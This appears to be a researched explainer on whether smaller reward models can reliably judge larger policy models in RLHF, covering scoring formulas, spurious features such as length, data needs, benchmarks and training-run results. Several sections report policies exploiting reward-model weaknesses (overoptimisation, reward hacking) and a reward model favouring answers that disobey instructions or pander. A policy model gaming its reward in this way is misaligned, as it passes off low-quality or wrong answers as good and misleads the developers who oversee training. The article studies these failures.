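# Can a smaller reward model reliably judge a larger policy model?

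## What a reward model does and why it is often smaller than the policy

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers use these scores to train the language model, called the policy, to write answers that score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model learns from people's judgements, though it now often learns from AI judgements too. Developers mainly use reward models for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear. For arithmetic or code with tests, a program can do the scoring instead.

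Developers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training; 6B means six billion of them. The reward model often has far fewer than the policy. In 2022 OpenAI used a 6B reward model to train a 175B policy, and in 2026 a team at Amazon used an 8B reward model to train a 106B policy. This saves a lot of computing, but the policy may have a good deal of knowledge that the reward model judging it lacks.

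### From preference labels to a trained policy

The standard example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its training in three steps. OpenAI first fine-tuned its language model GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts, which gave a starting policy. Contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair yields a preference label, a record of which of two answers the rater preferred. The reward model learned to predict these labels. In the last step, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored every answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model's scores took the place of contractors'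 labels in this step, so the policy could learn any errors the reward model had made about their preferences.

Raters disagree (the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time), so the reward model predicts a probability and not a verdict. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

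where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it by giving each answer a hidden positive strength p and setting the chance that A wins at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)); writing each strength as e^r turns this into the sigmoid.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference of 1.5 corresponds to a predicted 82% chance that a rater prefers A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B, in which case the parameters shift much further.

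Only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, so a single score means nothing by itself. In *Rufus-Air*, the Amazon project, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over several public datasets. The answers raters preferred averaged 17.06 in one dataset and −4.23 in another. The first set is not necessarily better, because the scores have no common zero.

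When the policy trains against these scores, the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. The KL distance measures this movement. To estimate it, we sample answers from the trained policy, calculate how many times more likely each has become than it was at the start, and average the natural logarithms of those ratios. The result is in nats. Zero means nothing has changed, and 5 nats means a typical answer is now about 150 times more likely than before.

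*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this objective. In the ideal trained policy, each answer's probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the answer's score and τ sets the strength of the penalty. With τ at 0.5, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 7.4, whether or not the answer deserved the point. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Some developers now leave the penalty out, as NVIDIA did in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025).

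A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores, including those that are high because the reward model made a mistake.

### Scalar reward models and generative judges

OpenAI's reward model was a scalar reward model, meaning it read a prompt and an answer and output one number. To build one, a developer takes a language model and replaces its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that has a single output. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), that language model is usually the starting policy. This makes the reward model the same size as the policy, so using a smaller one is a deliberate departure from the usual method.

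A generative judge gives its verdict in text, often after written reasoning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes one that receives a conversation and two candidate answers, and reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each. It then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each point of difference between its scores and the human scores.

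Such verdicts take a lot of compute. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and comparing every answer with every other would have taken 120 verdicts. NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with its neighbours, which took 16. With 128 prompts in a batch, that still comes to 2,048 pieces of written reasoning per training step, whereas a scalar reward model would only need to read 2,048 answers.

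Size affects scalar reward models and generative judges differently. In the comparisons in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models outperformed generative judges at 7B to 8B parameters but gained little from growing to 70B, while generative judges improved substantially between 7B and 32B. A developer who can run only a small judge therefore has some reason to choose a scalar one.

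### The InstructGPT choice

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters and used the same 6B reward model for all three. They had also tried 175B reward models, which could reach a lower validation loss, meaning they predicted held-out labels better. But training these larger models was less stable. This instability also mattered for the value function, a network that estimates how much reward to expect during reinforcement learning, because OpenAI initialized it as a copy of the reward model. Making both networks 175B would also have required much more computation. In preliminary experiments, the 6B reward models were stable across a wide range of settings and led to equally strong policies. Using one reward model for every policy size also made the policies easier to compare.

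Raters preferred the 175B InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. Part of that gain came from imitating human-written answers, but training against the reward model, which had about a twenty-ninth of the policy's parameters, improved the policy further. There is weaker evidence that a larger reward model would have added nothing, because it comes from those preliminary experiments and from policies far less capable than today's.

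### What developers report in 2025 and 2026

Small scalar reward models are still widely used, partly because anyone can download them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines five open reward models ranging from 7B to 70B, of which the most downloaded is an 8B model from Skywork. *Apertus* (2025) used a later 8B Skywork model to score the training answers for both sizes of its open model family. It scored a fixed set of answers in advance, which gave the policies little opportunity to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

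Chang and colleagues used an 8B reward model for a harder task, scoring new answers from a much larger policy during training. It worked within limits, which the team found by trial. On a varied set of prompts, the score rose slowly while the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. The team also excluded prompts with complicated instructions and prompts for multi-step tasks with tools, because the reward model could not reliably judge whether an answer met all the constraints. They settled on about 76,000 prompts from an older dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and ran this stage last so that the policy would have less time to exploit the score. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which another language model picks the better of two answers, the policy's win rate rose from 83% to 89% on hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing.

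The simplest reason to use a small judge is the volume of grading. In an earlier stage of the same project, which taught the policy to search the web, the judge had to grade 512 long search sessions at every step, so the team chose a 32B model and kept a stronger one for the final evaluation.

NVIDIA, by contrast, has mostly used reward models larger than its policies. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* is several times larger than the policies, and the judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* is nearly eight times larger. NVIDIA built that judge from a 235B model in the open Qwen series, and used the same base again in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). By *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the policy was larger than the judge. The paper reports that larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when it is "smaller or less capable", and that generative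 judges reduce the problem without removing it. This is an observation from development work, not a controlled experiment, but NVIDIA responded by building a new judge from the Ultra model itself. That judge later trained the much smaller policy in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek has stopped using a separate scalar reward model. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy also acts as the generative judge, grading answers against written criteria, and trains in both roles together.

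Many of these models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). The table gives the number of these active parameters in brackets.

| Source | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3B, 6B and 175B | 6B, scalar |
| *Apertus* | 8B and 70B | 8B, scalar |
| Chang and colleagues | 106B (12B) | 8B, scalar |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 8B and 14B | 72B, scalar |
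| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 30B (3B) | 235B (22B), generative |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 120B (12B) | 235B (22B), generative |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550B (55B) | 550B (55B), generative |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt* | 74B (9B) | 550B (55B), generative |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 284B (13B) and 1.6T (49B) | the policy itself, generative |

A judge can be larger than the policy only if a larger model exists. For its biggest policy, a developer can at best use a judge of about the same size, as NVIDIA and DeepSeek do.

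### What "smaller" and "reliable" can mean

Parameter count is the easiest meaning of "smaller" to look up, but only a rough guide to the others. The capability gap, the difference in knowledge and problem-solving ability between judge and policy, bears most directly on trust. A model with fewer parameters can be more capable in some areas. DeepSeek's 284B base model has less than half the parameters of its 671B predecessor, yet scores higher on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro (68.3 against 65.5), though lower on some coding tests. Skill at judging is more specific than general capability. When NVIDIA built scalar reward models from two 14B Qwen models for *Nemotron-Cascade*, the newer one, designed for reasoning, made the worse judge.

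A judge can also be smaller by using less computation per verdict. Amazon's 8B reward model has a thirteenth of its policy's parameters, but the policy uses only 12B of them per token, so the difference in computation per token is much smaller. For a model that reasons in writing, the length of the reasoning also matters. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a policy with a medium-effort mode that uses about 2.2 times fewer tokens than its regular mode, with a drop in accuracy of roughly 9%. Both modes use the same parameters. The judge behind *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt* was trained with a penalty on long reasoning, which reduces the computation this very large model needs for each verdict.

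"Reliable" is ambiguous too. It can mean that the reward model ranks a fixed set of answers correctly. Static accuracy measures this as the share of test cases where the reward model agrees with reference labels. "Reliable" can also mean that the reward model stays a good target while a policy trains against it, continually writing new answers and drifting towards whatever scores well.

In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade*, reward models with poor static accuracy usually produced poor policies, but the one with the best static accuracy did not necessarily produce the best policy. A reward model's reliability during training also depends on which policy is training and for how long. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies from 0.6B to 8B against the same reasoning judge and rated their quality with a separate reference model. The 8B policy reached the highest quality,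 but it peaked around step 130 and then declined, while the two smallest policies peaked only near the end of the run. The judge was the same in every case, so its static accuracy cannot explain the difference.

A small reward model may be able to judge a larger policy because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Someone who could never have found a proof may still be able to follow it line by line. A reward model has less to do than the policy because it only has to rank finished answers correctly.

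A smaller reward model may be unreliable because a wrong answer can score as well as a right one if the model lacks the knowledge to detect the error. Training then rewards these undetected errors, which makes them more common.

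## How reward models generalise from limited labels to new prompts

A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons but has to score answers to prompts that no rater saw. Many scoring rules can fit every comparison in a dataset and still rank other answers differently. Which rule the model learns depends partly on which features happen to correlate with good answers in the data, and partly on which features the model can detect.

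### How "longer" can stand in for "better"

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers to factual questions. Each pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, and the raters always choose the correct one. Correct answers are often more thorough, so the correct answer is longer in 90% of pairs. A small reward model has enough knowledge to identify the correct answer in 600 of the pairs, but it can identify the longer answer in all 1,000.

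The table shows how often three scoring rules would pick the correct answer, first on this dataset and then on two sets of new answers. The model can check 60% of the pairs in every column.

| Scoring rule | Training data (correct answer longer in 90%) | New answers (correct answer longer in 50%) | New answers (correct answer longer in 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer where the model can tell, otherwise a guess | 80% | 80% | 80% |
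| Always the longer answer | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Correct answer where the model can tell, otherwise the longer one | 96% | 80% | 64% |

Training favours the rule in the bottom row. In the 400 pairs that the model cannot check, the Bradley-Terry penalty is lowest when the longer answer scores about 2.2 points higher, which corresponds to a 90% chance that raters prefer it. This length bonus is the best prediction possible with the information available to the model, but it becomes harmful when a policy starts to write long wrong answers. The reward model then does worse on the uncheckable pairs than random guessing.

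Length is a spurious feature in this example because it correlates with good answers in the training data but doesn't make them good. Confident wording would work the same way. A reward model that could check all 1,000 pairs would reach 100% accuracy without using length, so a model that can check fewer pairs can raise its accuracy more by using spurious features.

More capable models can learn the wrong rule too. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-30B as a reward model on comparisons where the shorter answer was always better, then tested it on pairs where the longer answer was always better. The model kept choosing by length even when 10% of the 650 training pairs were counterexamples. In a run with 5% counterexamples, the training loss still fell to almost zero, so the model may have memorised the exceptions and kept the rule. Other wrong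 rules were easier to correct. In a test of whether the model favours answers that pander to the user, about six counterexamples out of 650 changed the result dramatically.

Reward models trained on ordinary preference data show similar biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates one feature of an answer at a time and compares the models' preferences with people's. The models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1%. Across all the features tested, the average correlation was +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models rewarded features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

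Developers have tried to remove length bias, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a test on maths questions, where a correct answer can be padded to several hundred words and stay correct. An older reward model scored the padded answers higher, while some recent ones overcorrected and scored them lower. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which balancing the training data by length weakened the link between length and score, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. The paper also warns that removing one spurious feature can make a reward model rely more on others that correlate with it, most likely flattery and expressed confidence. In the constructed example, a model that could no longer use length would still have 400 pairs it could not check, and would learn whichever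 remaining feature best predicted their labels.

### How many comparisons a reward model needs

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so they used the 6B InstructGPT reward model as a gold judge, treating its labels as correct. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained reward models of 3M to 3B parameters on different amounts of this data.

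Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models did not need much less data to pass this threshold, although some other findings inside OpenAI contradicted this. Gao and colleagues also checked whether the models had too few training steps. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, whereas using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

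The figure of 2,000 does not always apply. Clymer and colleagues used at most 650 comparisons per task, and LLaMA-30B still averaged 94% on new examples of the same tasks. Their model was ten times larger than the largest in the OpenAI experiment, and each of their pairs contained a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one. The OpenAI pairs came from a single policy, so many probably contained answers of similar quality. Subtler differences presumably take more examples to learn.

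Telling a reward model what to look for also reduces the number of labels it needs. In *CDRRM* (2026), a generative judge receives written criteria for each prompt along with the answers. Its performance improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples, then stayed flat up to 20,000. The paper's explanation is that the criteria leave the judge much less to learn from the labels.

A large set of comparisons can also cover few prompts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the OpenAI design with reward models of 0.6B to 4B, a 70B gold judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Every prompt contributes 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. InstructGPT's reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts. The variety of prompts is likely to matter as much as the number of comparisons when a reward model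 has to judge new prompts.

### Better labels instead of more labels

By 2025 developers could download tens of millions of preference pairs, but good ones were scarce. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the company Skywork AI collected 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the small starting set brought no improvement. An 8B reward model trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters.

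Skywork also trained reward models on pairs that human annotators had checked in three ways. The starting model averaged 71.0 on the benchmarks. The average rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 1.1 when they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer should contain. It rose by 3.2 when they could also use a search engine, AI assistants and a way to run code. Filtering by language models alone, without human examples to guide them, added 0.1.

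Liu and colleagues then took pairs that their process had filtered out, swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and added the pairs back. This consistently improved the reward models, which suggests that many of the public labels were the wrong way round. What a reward model can learn from a label is limited to what the rater was able to find out.

### Small models with the scores of large ones

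Very small reward models trained on this data reach average scores that once required 70B parameters. The table compares four Skywork models with INF-ORM, the strongest earlier 70B model in the comparison. The Skywork models are all built on the Qwen3 series and trained on the same 26 million pairs. The last three columns show scores on parts of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly tests whether a model can pick the best of several answers. "Ties" covers questions with more than one acceptable answer.

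| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | Maths | Factuality | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 0.6B | 70.9 | 71.6 | 58.2 | 34.0 |
| Skywork 1.7B | 75.2 | 72.7 | 65.8 | 48.7 |
| Skywork 4B | 77.8 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 67.4 |
| Skywork 8B | 79.3 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 72.9 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 73.8 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 86.2 |

The 0.6B model scores within three points of the 70B model, and the 1.7B model beats it. This mainly reflects differences in training data, because the 70B model was trained on older and less carefully checked pairs. Among the four models trained on the same data, each increase in size improves the score.

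Increasing the reward model's size from 0.6B to 8B parameters raises its maths score by 5 points and its factuality score by 22. Judging factual claims depends on knowing the facts, and a 0.6B model has little room to store them. The average score doesn't show this gap between maths and factuality, which matters to anyone using a small reward model to judge a much larger policy.

Reward models with the same parameter count can also perform differently. Skywork built another 8B model from Llama 3.1 with the same data, and it averaged 85.8, compared with 79.3 for the Qwen3 version.

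*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) tests reward models as small as 400M parameters. The models read the prompt and both answers together, then fill in a blank to indicate which answer is better. Pan trained a separate specialist for each area and compared them with a 70B reward model on the original RewardBench. The specialists scored slightly higher on reasoning (91.2 against 90.6) but lower on safety (89.3 against 92.8) and chat (78.8 against 89.7).

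Pan acknowledges that the comparison favours the small models in one respect, because the official test scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternative. A bigger limitation is that these results require three specialist models. A single 400M model trained on all the areas at once averaged 75.6, below both the 400M specialists (86.4) and the 150M specialists (78.4). Merging the specialists into one model by averaging their parameters did not work. So a 400M model can apparently learn one area of judgement well, but a general reward model has to handle any prompt.

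Benchmark labels can also correlate with spurious features. *UNMASK* (2026) searches datasets for surface features that predict the labels, and it found several in RewardBench 2, mostly related to length, list items and formatting. In the section on ties, length still predicted the label, although the designers had meant it to be neutral. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features reliably predicted the label. *UNMASK* did not test whether any particular reward model exploits these features, but a small model could in principle get some of its score from them.

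### New kinds of preference

Users want different things from the same question, but most benchmarks assume that one answer is better for everybody. A reward model trained on pooled labels may have learned only the average preference. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 cases. For each case, AI models wrote four answers that differed in style, for instance in how formal, concise or technical they were, and then four versions of the prompt, each suited to one of the answers. One version might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation to give teenagers at a community safety workshop. The reward model has to give the fitting answer the highest score of the four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

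The best of 24 reward models, a 235B Qwen3 model that ranked all four answers at once, scored 49.27%. Skywork's 8B scalar model nearly matched it at 49.16%. The 8B model scores 78.2% on RewardBench 2, so it loses roughly 29 points when the standard of a good answer changes from prompt to prompt, though the two tests also use different prompts and answers, which makes the comparison imprecise. When it had to choose between two answers, the 8B model was right 69.97% of the time.

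Zhou and Li also reworded every prompt twice without changing what it asked for. The 8B scalar model ranked the four answers identically for all three wordings in 57.95% of cases, while the 235B generative judge did so in only 16.34%. Despite having about thirty times as many parameters, the generative judge was no more accurate in this test and far less stable. Zhou and Li conclude that the problem lies partly in how a model produces its scores, not only in its capacity.

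The benchmark is limited because AI models wrote all the answers and the tailored prompts, the preferences concern only style, and nobody trained a policy against these reward models. If the weakness carries over to training, the policy would probably drift towards a single style for all users.

### New prompts

A reward model can be less accurate on new prompts even when the standard for judging answers stays the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using generative judges and questions with known answers. Their main dataset, DeepScaleR, has 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems. Several open models answered each problem 20 times. The researchers then paired correct answers with wrong ones from the same model, so that a judge could not learn to recognise the better model by its style.

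The judges were built from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, with 70,000 training pairs for each. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the judges to imitate correct written verdicts from GPT-4o, direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught them to favour correct verdicts over incorrect ones, and a third method combined the two. Each judge compared every test pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

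To measure the effect of new prompts, Singh and colleagues compared two test sets. Both contained new answers, but only one used problems that had appeared in training. Accuracy was lower on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons and 0.6 points higher in the other. The largest drop was 10.2 points, from 81.3% to 71.1%, for Mistral-24B, the largest judge. The drops were smaller on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, between 1.2 and 4.5 points.

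Memorisation may explain some of this loss. A judge may remember the solutions to problems it trained on, and a larger judge can probably remember more. That would make accuracy on familiar problems misleadingly high. Accuracy on unseen problems is the relevant figure for predicting how a judge will perform in use.

### Answers from newer and stronger models

A reward model's training data also goes out of date, because its answers come from the models available when it was collected. Singh and colleagues split their answer-writing models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the maths problems on a single try, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained judges on weak answers, then tested them on weak and strong answers to the same problems.

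All nine combinations of judge and training method did worse on the strong answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training a new judge on strong answers improved accuracy on them in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The table gives the results for SFT and DPO combined, and the accuracy of the same models before they were trained as judges.

| Judge | Untrained, weak answers | Untrained, strong answers | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
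|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 27.8% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8% | 29.1% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8% | 38.0% | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

Even before training, the models were 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the strong answers, so outdated training data does not explain all of the loss. Part of it probably arises because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Still, fresh data made up for most or all of the loss in these runs. It also did little harm on older answers, where judges trained on fresh data ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than those trained on weak answers.

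Training the old judge a little further on strong answers needs less training than starting again. The paper presents this as nearly as good, but its table of scores shows smaller gains. Further training with DPO raised accuracy on strong answers by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.0 for Ministral-8B and 0.7 for Mistral-24B. Starting again with DPO raised it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points, respectively.

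On MMLU-Pro, the drop from moving to stronger answers was only 0.1 to 1.8 points, so the size of the effect depends on the subject. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) had also found that reward models were less accurate on unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers, with unfamiliar answers having the larger effect. In the maths experiments of Singh and colleagues, unseen problems usually had the larger effect, though memorised solutions may account for the difference.

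The strong group in this study consists of open models from 2024 and early 2025, and current policies are far stronger. The same problem can arise within a single training run as the policy's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on.

### From easy cases to hard ones

For some tasks, nobody can supply reliable labels. One hope is that if developers label easy cases carefully, the reward model will apply the same standard to hard ones. Clymer and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 69 pairings of a training set and a different test set.

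The results looked very good at first. After learning to judge easy visual-pattern puzzles, LLaMA-30B reached 75% accuracy on much harder ones. When trained only on Python programming tasks, it judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy.

Results differed on other test sets, which were designed to reveal which rule the model had learned. If a prompt offered the responder $100 for disobeying the instruction, the reward model preferred the disobedient answer. It also favoured answers that repeated common misconceptions. Across all the tests, its verdicts were correct 66% of the time, but 70% of them matched a much cruder rule, which is to choose the answer that is more predictable to the original language model. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to recognise a helpful-sounding character from internet text, one that usually but not always follows instructions.

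Between 3B and 30B parameters, larger models did better when the topic or difficulty changed, but on average no better on the tests designed to expose a wrong rule. The researchers also tried several other ways of training or reading the model and collected the 15 hardest cases into a benchmark called GENIES. The best method was still near or below chance on six of them.

LLaMA-30B is now very old, and these particular failures may not recur in current models. Later results on transfer from easy to hard tasks were encouraging. According to *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), two 2024 studies found that training on easy examples can rival training on hard ones, and that a reward model trained on easy data can supervise training on harder data.

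Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests make generalising from limited labels look easier than it is. In typical test data, truth is the most noticeable difference between the answers, right and wrong answers are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets without these properties. They studied simpler methods than full reward models, such as probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They trained one probe on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it on maths solutions where the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions.

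Performance dropped when such distractions were prominent. On statements by politicians and other public figures, most methods picked up the statement's political leaning even when the prompt was about whether it was true. No method Canavan and colleagues tried was reliable on any of the three problems, and combining methods only partly helped. As in the length example, a feature that is easier to detect replaces the one that matters.

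There is also disagreement about whether language models' skill at writing, which no program can check, shows that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that people can judge writing quite reliably, so models probably improved at it through direct feedback. If so, writing provides no evidence about tasks such as open-ended research, where human feedback is unreliable. Experiments can't easily settle the matter, because measuring whether a reward model has generalised to such a task would require trustworthy labels, which the task lacks.

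## How a reward model's competence is tested and what the scores predict

The direct way to test a reward model is to train a policy against it and ask people whether the policy improved. That is too expensive to do for every candidate, so developers use cheaper tests. These tests are useful only if their scores predict the result of training.

### Agreement with held-out labels

The easiest test is for the developer to set aside some of the preference labels before training and then count how often the reward model agrees with them. This shows whether the model generalizes beyond its training examples. It can't reveal that the model relies on a spurious feature, because the held-out pairs contain the same correlations as the training pairs. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, a model that used length whenever it could not check the answer would still score 96%.

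Disagreement among raters also limits the score. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, so a reward model that matches labels like theirs 70% of the time may be close to the highest achievable score.

### Curated benchmarks

A benchmark tests a reward model on new cases, usually chosen so that one answer is clearly right. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas. About 70% are previously unpublished questions from real users, so they do not overlap with the tests that developers run on policies. In every area except Ties, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

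| Area | Prompts | What the reward model has to recognise | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors | Two language models that had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | An answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | Programs |
| Maths | 183 | A correct solution | Majority vote of models, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | A suitable response to a risky request | Written criteria and a manual check |
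| Focus | 495 | An answer to the question actually asked | Wrong answers respond to an altered question |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several equally good answers | Manual check |

A question in Ties might ask for a colour of the rainbow. The reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right answers.

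The factuality labels have a weakness that matters for judging strong policies. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of cases where the two labelling models disagreed. This probably removed many of the hardest cases, and any incorrect answer that both models missed is still labelled correct.

Size helps on this benchmark, but the model family can matter more. With the same training data, a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8 and one built from the 70B version scored 76.1. The gap on factuality was 7 points. But in maths, a reward model built from the 7B Qwen 2.5 scored 71.6, higher than the 70B Llama one at 69.9.

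In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The second contains 2,555 questions with checkable answers, taken from existing tests of knowledge, maths, science, coding and following instructions. All 32 answers to each question came from the same model, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising which model wrote the better answer. Frick and colleagues dropped most questions where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct.

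Some reward models scored poorly on both parts of the test. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* includes a baseline that rates answers by their length. On hard prompts, this baseline agreed with users' votes 59.8% of the time, slightly more often than NVIDIA's 340B reward model (59.3%). On the checkable questions, the baseline scored 46%, which is below chance, while the 340B model scored 61%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 8B reward models picked the correct answer from a pair only 55% to 57% of the time, and the best 70B model did so 59% of the time.

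Testing a reward model on a second general benchmark may add little information. Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their reward models on several benchmarks and calculated the correlation between the scores, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on the original RewardBench, and 0.95 and 0.89 with scores on the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations. Three of the 17 models were deliberately bad, which pushes these figures up.

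### Best-of-n selection

In a best-of-n test, a policy writes several answers to a question with a known solution, and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained only to imitate example answers, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

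Malik and colleagues had also tried using stronger models to write the answers, but so many were correct that the choice of reward model made too little difference to measure. The 0.87 figure therefore comes from judging a fairly weak policy.

The test can also show how a reward model performs under stronger selection. Frick and colleagues increased the number of answers from 1 to 32 and plotted how often the chosen answer was correct. On coding problems, stronger selection favoured wrong answers that the reward models scored too highly, and many models chose correct answers less often once the number of answers passed a certain point. But even with 32 answers, the reward model only scores what the starting policy would write, while training can move a policy towards answers it would almost never have written before.

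### A full training run

Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the policy generated 16 answers, and the researchers paired the one the reward model scored highest with another of the 16. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which. The table compares the resulting ratings with how often each reward model agreed with users on the benchmark's hard prompts.

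| Reward model | Agreement with users, hard prompts | Rating of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| *Policy before this training* | | *1178* |
| Skywork 8B (2024) | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

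The best policy gained 38 points, which means users would prefer it to the original about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models, including three of the four largest, produced no improvement. The table shows that parameter count is a poor way to choose among these models, but they also differ in training data, so it doesn't establish that larger reward models are worse.

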